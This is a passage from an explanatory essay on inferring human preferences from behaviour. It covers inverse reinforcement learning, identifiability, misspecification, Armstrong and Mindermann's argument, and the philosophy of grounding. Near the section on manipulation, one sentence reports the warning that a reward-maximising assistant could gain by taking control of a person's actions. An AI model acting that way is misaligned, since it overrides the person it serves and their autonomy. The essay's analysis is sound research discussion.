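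Explicit models of human error help only with the biases they include. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues that tested IRL with many models from behavioural psychology. A wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred rewards, and the errors shrank as the model became more accurate.

### Learning the planner from data

Researchers could instead try to learn how people err. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah and co-authors (2019) trained a neural network to act as a planner, the part of a behavioural model that turns a reward function into a policy. Their simulated people moved around small grids to collect rewards. Some planned optimally, while others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged how likely their moves were to succeed.

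Shah and co-authors tried two procedures. In the first, they trained the network on behaviour and the true rewards from some grids, so that it learned how the simulated person planned, and then used that planner to infer the rewards on new grids. This requires some tasks with known rewards and a person who plans the same way on every task. In the second, they knew none of the rewards. They first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, which built in the assumption that people are close to optimal, and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's planner from their rewards, so some assumption of this kind is necessary.

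The results were mixed. Learning the planner could lead to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing an exact planner with a neural network, which only approximates planning, lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained. The researchers concluded that, for the foreseeable future, methods would need to combine learning from data with what is already known about human biases. The loss from using a network may well be smaller with current networks, but a better network would not remove the need for known rewards or an assumption of near-optimality.

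### Reward functions that behaviour cannot distinguish

Even if the behavioural model is perfectly accurate, several reward functions may fit the data equally well. More data of the same kind does not remove this ambiguity, which is called partial identifiability. Skalse and Abate work out exactly how much ambiguity remains under the common behavioural models, assuming finitely many states and actions and access to the person's complete policy, which unlimited data would provide.

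The main source of ambiguity is potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by

β Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The person gains βΦ(s′) on entering s′ and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later. The loss is discounted by β, so the two cancel.

Suppose Ana's book is upstairs. She can use her phone for a reward of 5, or fetch the book for −2. With the book in her hand, she can read it for 10 or give up and use the phone for 5. If β is 0.9 per step, fetching and reading is worth −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7, which is more than she gets from using the phone at the start. Now let Φ be 10 for the state in which she holds the book and 0 for every other state. Fetching then gives −2 + 9 = 7, reading gives 10 − 10 = 0, and giving up gives 5 − 10 = −5. Fetching and reading is still worth 7, using the phone at the start is still worth 5, and reading is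 still worth 5 more than giving up. Both reward functions therefore predict the same behaviour, including the same errors, even though Ana dislikes climbing the stairs and enjoys reading under the first, but enjoys fetching books and gets nothing from reading them under the second.

Another kind of change moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Suppose Ana finds a message half the time she checks her phone. A reward of 10 for a message and 0 for no message has the same average as the reverse, so we would predict the same amount of checking from either.

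Skalse and Abate prove that these two kinds of change are the only ones that leave behaviour the same when people are Boltzmann-rational or follow the maximum causal entropy model. Neither kind affects how the reward function ranks policies, so a method with the right behavioural model can work out which of any two policies is better under the person's reward function. Optimal behaviour provides much less information. Even if the person shows every optimal action in each state, the method learns which policies are best but usually not how the others rank. If the person might leave out some equally good actions, the method can't reliably identify the best policies either, because someone who always does the same thing may be indifferent to everything.

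This holds only while the world and the discount factor stay the same. If messages start to arrive 90% of the time, checking the phone is worth 9 under one of the two reward functions above and 1 under the other. In the book example, lowering the discount factor β to 0.5 makes fetching and reading the book worth −2 + 5 = 3 under the first reward function and 7 under the second. Ana should then use the phone under the first and fetch the book under the second.

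A small change in β can have the same effect. With a potential of 1,000 for holding the book, fetching gives 898 and reading gives −990. At β = 0.9 the plan is still worth 7. At β = 0.91 it is worth −2.9, less than the phone, while under the original rewards it is worth 7.1, still more than the phone. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises for any change in the discount factor and any environment in which actions make a difference. On their scale, the distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. For any observed policy, the reward functions that fit it include pairs whose distance after the change is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1.

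This is a worst-case result. Ana's behaviour does not rule out a reward of −990 for reading, but a sensible method would not necessarily infer one. A method that favours small or simple rewards would probably do much better after a small change, but partly because it assumes that people's rewards are small or simple, which Ana's behaviour does not establish.

### When the behavioural model is wrong

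Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed behavioural model and how people really choose. Skalse and Abate count a method as robust to a misspecification if every reward function it could infer is equivalent to the true one. They consider two standards of equivalence: having the same best policies, and ranking all policies the same way.

By the first standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates a wide range of errors, including ones that don't follow its exponential formula. It leads to the right best policies as long as the person takes every action with some positive probability and, in every state, takes the best actions most often. This condition is also necessary, so a method that assumes Boltzmann choice has no guarantee if the person usually errs in even one state. Someone who picks the better of two options 51% of the time in every state meets the condition. Ana does not, if we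 assume that her rewards attach to the phone and the book and that exponential discounting is the right way to add them up. One option is then better at both times of day, and she usually picks the other at one of them.

(A method with more freedom could fit Ana's picks exactly, by adding a separate reward for the act of choosing the book in the morning. It would then conclude that she enjoys making the choice, which may be true of some people but is a poor explanation of a reversal that discounting caused.)

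A method that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice is sure to get the whole ranking of policies right only if the person is exactly Boltzmann-rational. It can be wrong about the temperature, because that only multiplies all the rewards by the same positive number, which leaves the ranking unchanged. A method that uses the maximum causal entropy model can likewise be wrong only about the weight on randomness. If a method assumes optimal choice, none of its assumptions about the person's behaviour can be wrong.

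The results for the discount factor and for the way actions change the world are much worse. Suppose a method assumes β = 0.90 and the person's true β is 0.91. Skalse and Abate prove that, for all three models, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed on the distance between the inferred and true reward functions. They find this surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and can have trouble establishing afterwards which one a person used.

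They also show that, under any behavioural model in which behaviour changes continuously with rewards, a tiny error in the observed policy can lead to a completely wrong reward function. The proof considers people who are almost indifferent between everything, since a slight change in their behaviour can reverse their apparent ranking. This result is less troubling than the one about discounting, because such people are probably rare and a method could exclude them by assuming that rewards have some minimum size.

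### When people really do discount hyperbolically

Using the right discount function may not be enough to avoid these problems. Skalse and Abate consider people who discount in any way and choose by a version of the Boltzmann formula, with values that suit a naïve, sophisticated or resolute person. They assume that the method is given the person's type, how they discount and how their actions affect the world, and that every sequence of actions ends within a fixed number of steps.

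A method with all this knowledge can predict what the person will do, but it may not be able to tell what would be best for them by a more consistent standard. Only exponential discounting never leads to preference reversals, so a designer who wants to help Ana and has to settle the conflict between her mornings and evenings might apply it to her rewards. That requires knowing her rewards well enough to apply a discount function other than her own.

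The book upstairs shows why this can fail. If Ana discounts hyperbolically, with k = 1 per step, the original rewards make fetching and reading worth −2 + 10/2 = 3, so she tends to use the phone, which is worth 5. She would behave in exactly the same way if the rewards were 3 for fetching, 0 for reading and −5 for giving up with the book in her hand, because fetching and reading would still be worth 3 and reading would still beat giving up by 5. But if the designer then discounts exponentially with β = 0.9, fetching and reading is worth 7 under the original rewards, so Ana should read, and 3 under the changed rewards, so she should use the phone. Since Ana behaves the same way under both sets of rewards, the designer can't tell from her behaviour in this situation which set is right.

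The theorem requires at least one state that the person can make more or less likely by their choice of action, which almost every environment of this kind has. It also requires the designer's β to differ from the weight that the person gives to a reward one step away, which is 0.5 for Ana. (Even if the two are equal, the problem still occurs in some environments with more steps.) When both conditions hold, for any true reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different best policies under the designer's β.

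Observing Ana in other situations might help by ruling out some of the reward functions that fit her behaviour in the first. Skalse and Abate note that Cao and colleagues reduced the ambiguity this way for people who discount exponentially.

### People who are still finding out what they like

The methods so far assume that a person's policy is fixed and that they keep making errors at the same rate. But people make some errors less often as they learn. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries films from many genres before discovering that they like thrillers. A recommendation system has data on which films the person chooses but not on how much they enjoy them.

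The weakest assumption they consider is that the person is a no-regret learner. This means that the average reward the person misses per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks to zero over time. The system can then treat the person's latest choice as the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the system misses at most 1 more in total reward by acting on this guess than the person misses while learning. For tasks with several states, the system copies the person's latest action in each state, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

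When a system infers preferences from a no-regret learner's choices, it can guarantee only that it will identify a best option, not how much better that option is than the others. For example, someone who watches only thrillers would make the same choices whether they found every other genre worthless or just as good. The system would need to know the difference if thrillers became unavailable.

A person who keeps making informative mistakes reveals more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider someone who chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of the rewards that improve with experience. The system counts how often the person picks each option and works backwards from the shares:

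estimated reward of a = T × (ln share of a − average of ln share over all options)

If someone watches 600 thrillers, 300 comedies and 100 documentaries, and T is 1, the system puts thrillers ln 2 = 0.69 above comedies, and comedies ln 3 = 1.10 above documentaries. It will rate documentaries too high at first if the person watched most of them before learning that they dislike them. This error shrinks as the person watches more films, because the early choices make up a smaller share of the total.

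The researchers prove that, with high probability, the average error of these estimates shrinks towards zero. They assume that the system knows T, that the person's own estimates approach the true rewards quickly enough, and that the person tries every option. The guarantee weakens if the person rarely picks some options. It also covers only the differences between rewards, so the researchers fix the sum of the rewards in advance. In tasks with several states, the system learns the long-run values of actions, not the rewards behind them.

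This approach could explain Ana's evenings only if she were gradually learning something. Her choices should then change over the 100 days. If she picks the phone as often in the last month as in the first, a model of learning does little to explain her choices.

### Choosing when several reward functions remain

When several reward functions fit the data (partial identifiability), most methods pick any one of them and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this doesn't show how badly things could go if another candidate were correct. They keep all the candidates and, depending on what the developer wants to use the result for, choose the action, policy or estimate with the smallest worst-case loss over that set.

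Suppose that the two reward functions in the example of hyperbolic Ana, with the book upstairs, are the only candidates, and that the designer has to choose a policy for her using β = 0.9. If the original rewards are correct, reading is worth 7 and the phone is worth 5, so choosing the phone loses 2. If the changed rewards are correct, reading is worth 3, so choosing to read loses 2. The robust policy is to toss a coin, which loses 1 on average in either case. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task. If it is too large, the data are not good enough, and the designer should collect more or accept a weaker guarantee.

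The true loss can't exceed this worst case if the set contains the true reward function. Whether it does depends on the behavioural model, because the model determines which reward functions fit the behaviour. If Ana discounts hyperbolically and the developer assumes that she discounts exponentially, the set may not contain her true reward function, and the true loss could then exceed the worst case. A developer can reduce this risk by assuming less. One option Lazzati and Metelli list is to assume only that the person's behaviour falls short of the best by no more than a fixed amount. This leaves more reward functions in the set, so the worst-case loss will usually be larger.

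The changed rewards for fetching, reading and giving up are one of infinitely many sets of rewards that predict the same behaviour. Without a limit on the size of the rewards, the worst case would be infinitely bad, so Lazzati and Metelli keep every reward between 0 and 1. They have also developed an algorithm, Rob-ReL, that uses limited data to estimate how much better one policy is than another.

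If the developer wants a reward function as the result, the robust choice may be one that does not fit the data. Suppose Ana discounts with either k = 1 or k = 2, so the candidates are the two pairs of rewards that match her rates: 21.6 for the phone and 41.4 for the book, or 11.3 and 31.5. The pair with the smallest worst-case distance from the truth is halfway between them, at about 16.4 and 36.4. These rewards predict that Ana will pick the book on about 85% of evenings if k = 1 and about 1% if k = 2, but she actually picks it on 30%. The developer would know that this reward function is wrong, but its worst-case error would be smaller than that of either pair that reproduces her choices.

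## Can behaviour alone show which choices are mistakes?

Whether Ana's evenings with the phone count as lapses depends largely on the behavioural model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't show which model is right, however much of it an observer sees.

### Splitting behaviour into wants and planning

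Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is their planner, which contains all their rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that it predicts everything the person does. To separate the problem from a shortage of data, they assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up.

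In their set-up a policy picks one action in each state, so suppose that Ana always picks the book in the morning and the phone in the evening. These four pairs all predict that:

| Reward function | Planner | Ana's mistakes | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the book is worth 1 in the morning and 0 in the evening; picking the phone is the reverse | Takes the highest immediate reward | None | Leaving her alone |
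| The phone is worth 5 at once, the book 9 a day later | Discounts hyperbolically | Picking the phone in the evening | Silencing the phone |
| The phone is worth −5 at once, the book −9 a day later | Reverses the sign of every reward, then discounts hyperbolically | Picking the book in the morning | Hiding the book |
| Everything is worth 0 | Picks the book in the morning and the phone in the evening, whatever the rewards | None | Nothing |

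(The last two columns count a reward as equally good whenever it arrives.)

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that returns the same policy whatever reward function it receives. Ana's picks therefore don't rule out any reward function, even one that depends only on how often she climbs the stairs.

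Unlike the ambiguity from potential shaping, this one would remain however many environments the observer saw, because the policy already covers every situation.

An assistant that has to act anyway can do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Everitt and co-authors proved in 2017 for agents that observe a corrupted reward. Under this bound, whatever policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function for which its regret, or shortfall from the best policy, is at least half the largest possible regret.

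The bound holds because every reward function R has a negative, −R, which turns the worst policy into the best. A policy's regret under R plus its regret under −R equals the distance between the best and worst policies under R, so one of the regrets must be at least half that distance. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and an app decides how Ana spends one evening, the largest possible regret is 2, from imposing an option worth −1 when the other is worth 1. An app that always imposes the book risks a regret of 2, while one that tosses a coin risks 1, and no other rule has a smaller worst case. Ana's behaviour can't rule out the worst case, even if it is unlikely.

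### Why simplicity does not settle it

Results like these usually matter much less once simple explanations get more credence than contrived ones. A planner that ignores all rewards and just reproduces Ana's habits looks contrived, so one might expect Occam's razor to rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object in a given programming language. They consider three pairs of planner and reward function that nobody would accept as an account of a person. The first pairs an indifferent planner, which returns the policy π for any reward function, with a reward of 0 for everything. The second pairs a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The third pairs an anti-greedy planner, which takes the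 action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of the second pair's reward function.

All three degenerate pairs are nearly as short as the simplest compatible pair. Suppose the program for that simplest pair is 10,000 bits long. A few more instructions apply its planner to its reward function, which produces the policy. A few more wrap the policy in an indifferent planner, or turn it into a reward for doing whatever the policy does. If the extra instructions take 100 bits, each degenerate pair needs at most 10,100 bits.

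A similar argument applies to reversed pairs. Negating both the planner and the reward function takes only a short instruction, so a sensible account of Ana and its exact opposite have programs of similar length. Penalising programs that run slowly doesn't seem to help either. The indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy it contains, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof for the other two degenerate pairs, assuming a planner can read the code of a reward function.

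It is a theorem that a planner exists for every reward function, that the regret bound holds, and that the three degenerate pairs predict the policy. The claims about program length are proved only for languages in which the extra instructions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann call such languages "reasonable" and leave to intuition how short the instructions must be. Some restriction is needed because someone could design a language in which a sensible account of Ana has the one-character program "0" and every rival account has an enormous one.

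The remaining step, that sensible accounts are much longer than the shortest compatible pair, is a conjecture. If each extra bit halves the credence a pair should get, a pair 100 bits longer than the shortest should get almost none. The degenerate pairs should therefore get more credence than the sensible account only if that account is longer than they are.

### How good is the conjecture?

Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons to believe that a sensible account of behaviour is complex. First, it must state how large each bias is, and biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, it must settle questions on which people disagree. American and Indian observers explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Participants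 in a 1974 study disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Third, people have looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour for a very long time without finding one.

None of these reasons is decisive. A sensible account could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If brains contain something like wants and something like planning, the shortest program that generates Ana's behaviour may well include both.

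The argument also seems to prove too much, since a parallel argument would make Occam's razor useless in physics, and few people would accept that conclusion. Physicists explain events by laws that act on initial conditions. One could instead posit an empty beginning and a single law that lists every event in history. Building that law from the true laws takes only a few extra instructions, just as building the indifferent planner from a sensible pair does.

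That comparison is a good reason to doubt the conjecture, but it is weaker evidence that we can find Ana's preferences by favouring simplicity. An observer who can predict all her picks still has to say which part of the program represents what she wants, and the shortest program may have no such part. Most people would call it a bias to pay more for chocolate after seeing a high number, but not to pay more because the chocolate tastes better. Those labels don't affect what anyone pays, so the shortest program that predicts the payments need not include them.

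The reversed pairs are a problem even if the conjecture is false. A planner that maximises a score for pleasure takes about as much code as one that minimises a score for displeasure, so even a strict preference for short programs can't be relied on to pick the right one. If one is a few bits shorter, the difference probably reflects the programming language rather than anything about Ana.

### The assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

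Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational. The observer cannot get these from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people call each other irrational all the time and often agree about it. Their theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share some assumptions of this kind.

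The conclusion seems right, given that the only evidence is behaviour. But the shared assumptions could still be false, and the differences between American and Indian observers suggest that people only partly share them.

An observer also may not need to assume much. Suppose the observer assumes only that Ana's morning picks get her what she wants more often than chance would. That rules out the reversed pair, in which every morning pick is wrong, and the empty pair, in which no pick is better than any other. Two accounts remain. Either she is present-biased, or what she wants changes with the hour. The observer could choose between them by assuming that how good an evening is for Ana doesn't depend on when she picks it, but someone who defends her evening picks would deny that assumption.

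The choice of pair also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose notifications make Ana pick the phone every night. Under one compatible pair, she is rationally pursuing a new reward, while under another, the notifications are overriding an old one. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting a person in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret by their own reward function, so identifying it requires choosing a pair first. They also warn that even if designers choose the right pair, an assistant that maximises a person's reward function can gain by taking control of what the person does if they often act against that function.

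### Watching people in more situations

Economists have long worked on a related question in dynamic discrete choice, called the identification problem. It is whether a person's observed choices uniquely determine the hidden structure behind them, which consists of a discount factor, a reward function and beliefs about what each action leads to. Rawat and Rust explain that they don't, because the probabilities with which someone picks each action reveal only the differences between the long-run values of actions in the same state. For example, with two states and two actions in each, there are two free probabilities but four unknown rewards.

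Rawat and Rust also give a reward function that fits any behaviour. It sets each action's reward to the logarithm of that action's observed probability. For Ana's mornings, the rewards are ln 0.9 = −0.11 for the book and ln 0.1 = −2.30 for the phone. The exponentials of these rewards are 0.9 and 0.1, so the Boltzmann formula with a temperature of 1 returns exactly the observed probabilities. This is much like rewarding a greedy planner for whatever the person does, but adapted to people whose choices vary.

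Economists get a unique answer by making more assumptions. They commonly assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, and they often fix the discount factor in advance. Then they either restrict the reward function to a formula with few unknowns or treat the reward of one action in each state, called an anchor, as known. One anchor per state leaves as many unknown rewards as there are free probabilities. In a study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, Lee and co-authors assumed that readers who quit a story get a reward of 0 from then on. If an anchor is wrong, the model can still fit every choice perfectly, but its rewards will be wrong, and its predictions about new situations may be too.

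All this assumes that people choose as well as they can. In dynamic discrete choice, choices look random only to the researcher, because the person is responding to circumstances the researcher doesn't see. On the ten mornings when Ana picked the phone, she may have been expecting a call. Bayesian IRL, an early machine-learning method, uses a similar formula but treats the variation as error. The two approaches give the same probabilities for a single choice with no later consequences. Suppose a researcher gives Ana separate rewards for mornings and evenings. Of her 200 picks, the 40 that go against her usual choice at that hour are then all mistakes under Bayesian IRL, but none of them are under dynamic discrete choice.

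Observing a person's choices in varied settings narrows down the rewards that could explain them. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and co-authors proved that two environments in which actions have sufficiently different consequences are enough to identify a person's rewards up to a constant. Their proof assumes the planner is known, however. An observer can test a particular planner by assuming it stays the same across settings and rejecting it if its predictions fail. But if a planner and reward together predict the person's choices, the reversed pair will predict them equally well in every setting.

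Accurate predictions alone can't show which choices were mistakes either. Todd and Wolpin fitted a structural model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treated group would respond. That is impressive evidence that the model captures something stable about people's behaviour, but it can't help us choose between two accounts that make all the same predictions and disagree only about which choices were mistakes.

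Evidence about beliefs can identify mistakes when there is little doubt about what someone wants. Anderson and co-authors assumed that a professional tennis player gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form beliefs could take, they inferred from players' serves what the players believed about where to aim, and attributed poor choices to distorted beliefs. This still requires a normative assumption about the reward function, but hardly anyone would dispute that professionals want to win. Directly measuring Ana's beliefs could identify her mistakes in a similar way. If she expects to spend twenty minutes on her phone and regularly spends two hours, her belief is wrong, and the error matters to her choice if she cares how long she spends.

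Rawat and Rust note that economists and machine learning researchers have done relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on distinguishing failures to optimise from mistaken beliefs.

### Asking people which choices were mistakes

Asking Ana which picks were mistakes doesn't solve the problem, because her answer is also behaviour and the theorem covers it. A planner that ignores all rewards can produce the sentence "I should have read last night" as easily as it produces a pick. Her statement helps only if we assume it is more likely to be right than her picks.

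That assumption comes up in the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay about learning a utility function from human behaviour. The function scores whole histories, and it is meant to capture what people care about so well that an AI system could pursue it better than they could themselves. The essay allows unlimited computing power and data, including how a person would act in any simulated world with any false memories.

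One proposal in the discussion is for the system to learn in two stages. It would first learn only how a person wants their life to go while they work out their values, perhaps with a safe place to think and some help. It would then learn their full utility function from lives that fit that description. One objection is that this assumes a model of human error in which people may be mistaken in anything they do except when they say how they want their life to go. They might be mistaken about that too. For example, people say they want to be free from manipulation, but they might be better off letting an AI system argue with them about what they care about. The proposer agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken, or at least not entirely right, about how he wants his own life to go.

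Ana's statements may conflict, as her picks do. At breakfast she might call what she did last night a lapse, then at eleven that night call the morning's plan a fantasy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. Trusting what Ana says on reflection is still a much better assumption than trusting every pick. A designer can ask for her reasons, show her the record and see whether she changes her answer. The assumption is also explicit, so she can object to it.

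### Looking inside the mind

Two people can do the same thing for opposite reasons, and how they reached the decision may show the difference. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She has to call or fold, and she calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose.

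In this situation, the two reward functions are negatives of each other. If Alice were a computer program, it seems that someone could tell what she wants by reading her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half.

This evidence goes beyond behaviour, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But the evidence is useful only if the variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that chance, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain. To do the same for Ana, a neuroscientist would need a theory of which brain states represent which outcomes, and which states count as wanting something rather than as mere habit or craving. If Ana's brain assigned a high value to the phone every evening, one person could call that her preference and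 another the mechanism of her lapse. Knowledge of the brain would still make some accounts much less credible. The reversed pair, for instance, needs a process that works out what Ana wants and then steers her away from it, and there is no reason to expect to find one.

### The same dispute in welfare economics

Economists who judge policies by what people choose need a way to handle conflicting choices. In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed one that avoids claims about the mind. They distinguish the options from the ancillary conditions of a choice, such as the time of day or the order in which the options appear. These conditions may affect what someone picks, but the economist doesn't treat them as part of what the person gets. Under their method, one option is unambiguously better than another if the person never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the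 conditions.

This criterion can't rank the book and the phone for Ana, because she sometimes picks each over the other in both the morning and the evening. Counting only her usual picks would still leave a conflict, since she usually picks the book in the morning and the phone in the evening. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow economists to set aside choices when other evidence shows that the person misunderstood the situation. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look the wrong way before they step into the road, but this doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. Setting aside Ana's evening picks would favour the book, and setting aside her morning picks would favour the phone, but she seems to understand her options perfectly well at both times.

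Many behavioural economists have tried to work out what people would have chosen without any errors of reasoning. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this approach in 2016, calling it preference purification. In their view, it treats a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices, and there is no psychological evidence that such an inner agent exists. For example, a customer in a cafeteria might take whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. Even someone who reasoned perfectly might still want cake more on seeing it first. The customer can work out by reasoning what each choice will lead to, but that doesn't guarantee a preference that is independent of the display.

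If they are right, the problem is more basic than the one Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem identifies. The theorem allows that Ana has one true reward function that her behaviour does not reveal. Without an inner rational agent, she might have no such function.

Daniel Hausman replied that purification need not assume an inner agent. An economist can correct a particular error, such as a false belief, and ask what the person would then prefer, without supposing that the person already had a complete and consistent set of preferences. Bernheim has likewise defended a standard based on whether people misunderstood their options or the consequences when they chose, without appeal to hidden true preferences.

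These replies work for the visitor who looks the wrong way, but less well for Ana if she knows what both kinds of evening are like. An economist could then accept that neither set of picks is a mistake, or count giving in to temptation as a mistake even when the person understands what they are choosing. Her picks provide no evidence for one standard over the other.

### Constructing preferences instead of discovering them

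In his later work, Armstrong gave up on finding a complete reward function that already exists in the person and proposed constructing one instead. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the approach as a kind of IRL in which the AI system does most of the inference, while people supply the assumptions and the procedure for combining the results.

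The procedure starts with partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes within a mental model of a limited situation. At breakfast, Ana imagines waking up rested and favours the book. At night, she imagines half an hour of videos and favours the phone. She may also have preferences about her preferences, such as a wish to care less about her phone. The procedure sorts all of these into categories, combines the ordinary ones by weight, and lets her preferences about preferences change the weights. If the morning and evening comparisons started with equal weight, her wish to care less about the phone could make the result favour the book.

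*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple invented agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences. The example suggests there may be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences than the one in the original proposal.

Other difficulties are more serious. To find partial preferences, the system has to know what a person's mental models are about, which is the same problem as labelling the variables in Alice's head. It must then extend comparisons between familiar situations to every possible future. Someone who values happy experiences may have no idea which unfamiliar kinds of mind can have them, and it isn't clear that the system could find out through better curve-fitting. Giving weight to higher-order preferences is also risky, because people can hold principles about their own values that they would find disastrous if a powerful system applied them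 consistently.

The weights and categories are normative assumptions. Armstrong presents the result as an adequate synthesis of contradictory preferences, not a discovery of what the person wanted all along, and he hopes that many reasonable versions of the procedure would at least avoid terrible outcomes. That is a sensible aim, but it makes errors harder to define. If the procedure ranks the book first, there may be no further fact about Ana's true preferences to check this against. A designer could ask whether she accepts the ranking, but her answer may depend on whether she is asked in the morning or the evening, and the designer would have to choose between them.

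## If value is grounded in preferences, does it reduce to them?

Suppose that Ana has a settled preference after all. At breakfast and at bedtime, she prefers an evening with the book to an evening with her phone, and the designer of a reward model has found this out. The designer might say that an evening with the book is better for Ana because she prefers it. The claim that "better for Ana" just means "preferred by Ana" goes further. If it is true, a model that is right about her preferences is also right about what is better for her. Philosophers who agree that preferences make things good for people can still disagree about this further claim.

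### Identity, supervenience, grounding and reduction

Everything is identical to itself and to nothing else. "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" are two names for one man. If being better for Ana were identical to being preferred by her, the two phrases would likewise name one relation between evenings.

Properties of kind A supervene on properties of kind B if two things can't differ in A without also differing in B. Berker (2015), in *The Unity of Grounding*, traces the philosophical use of the term to R. M. Hare, who in 1952 imagined two paintings, one an exact replica of the other. Hare's point was that nobody could sensibly call one good and the other not while holding that they differed in no other way. Similarly, what is better for Ana supervenes on what she prefers if it could not have been different unless her preferences had been different.

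Grounding, the "in virtue of" relation, is different from causation. In *Ground, Essence, and the Metaphysics of Metanormative Non-Naturalism*, McPherson and Plunkett give the example of Roberto, who is smiling. A joke caused him to smile, but he is smiling in virtue of how his facial muscles are arranged. Similarly, the book might be better for Ana in virtue of her preferring it.

A reduction is an account of what it is for something to be the case. For example, to be a square just is to be a rectangle with equal sides. Value for Ana would reduce to preference if the book's being better for her just is her preferring it. Rosen stresses in *Metaphysical Dependence* that such an account concerns things rather than words, so it can be true even if the two descriptions differ in meaning.

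Supervenience is a poor guide to whether value depends on preference, because it can hold in both directions. Suppose that, necessarily, Ana prefers one evening to another exactly when it is better for her. Then what is better for her supervenes on what she prefers, and vice versa. This would be true whether her preferences made evenings better or she infallibly judged which evenings were better for some other reason. Berker credits Michael DePaul with a similar point from 1987. If utilitarians are right, an act is right exactly when it produces at least as great a balance of pleasure over pain as any alternative. The two properties then supervene on each other, but utilitarians hold that the balance of pleasure over pain makes the act right, not the reverse.

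Grounding also cannot be defined as supervenience that holds in only one direction. The set whose only member is Socrates exists because Socrates exists, and not the other way round, although neither could exist without the other. Jaegwon Kim, probably the best-known advocate of supervenience, wrote in 1990 that supervenience only describes a pattern, which a deeper dependence might explain.

### No fact grounds itself

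Rosen treats grounding as a relation between facts, in which several facts can together ground one. He doesn't try to define it in simpler terms, but sets out principles that it seems to obey. Grounding is irreflexive, meaning that no fact grounds itself, alone or with others. It is also asymmetric, so if one fact helps to ground a second, the second does not help to ground the first. He also assumes that if one fact grounds a second and the second grounds a third, the first grounds the third, and that a fact's full grounds guarantee it with metaphysical necessity.

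Let V be the fact that an evening with the book is better for Ana than one with the phone, and let P be the fact that she prefers the evening with the book. Suppose P grounds V. If V and P were the same fact, V would ground itself, which the irreflexivity of grounding rules out. So V and P are different facts. The argument also works if several of Ana's preferences ground V together, because a fact can't be one of its own grounds.

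If preferences make things good for people, then facts about what is good for them are not identical to facts about those preferences. Because grounding is asymmetric, V also doesn't help to ground P. Ana may still say that she prefers the book because it is better for her, but she is then giving her reason for preferring it, not a ground in Rosen's sense.

This gives a designer less freedom than it may seem. If P fully grounds V, and full grounds guarantee what they ground, then the book is better for Ana whenever she prefers it. A model that ranked the phone first would then be wrong, even though V and P are different facts. If the same holds for all her preferences, they settle the ranking wherever she has one, so anything else that makes evenings better for her can matter only where she has no preference.

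Some philosophers deny that grounds guarantee what they ground. Berker names Jonathan Dancy as the most prominent. Dancy argues that the fact that someone would enjoy an activity can fully ground their having a reason to do it, even though something would disable that reason in other circumstances. If value works like this, Ana's preference may be all that makes the book better tonight, but it might not make the book better on a night when she held it only because she had mistaken a dull book for a good one. Philosophers more commonly handle such cases by changing the grounds, for instance from what Ana prefers to what she would prefer if she were fully informed. Either way, a model can justifiably depart from her actual preferences only if they don't always suffice to make things better for her, and the fact that V and P are distinct doesn't establish this.

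### Whether reduction excludes grounding

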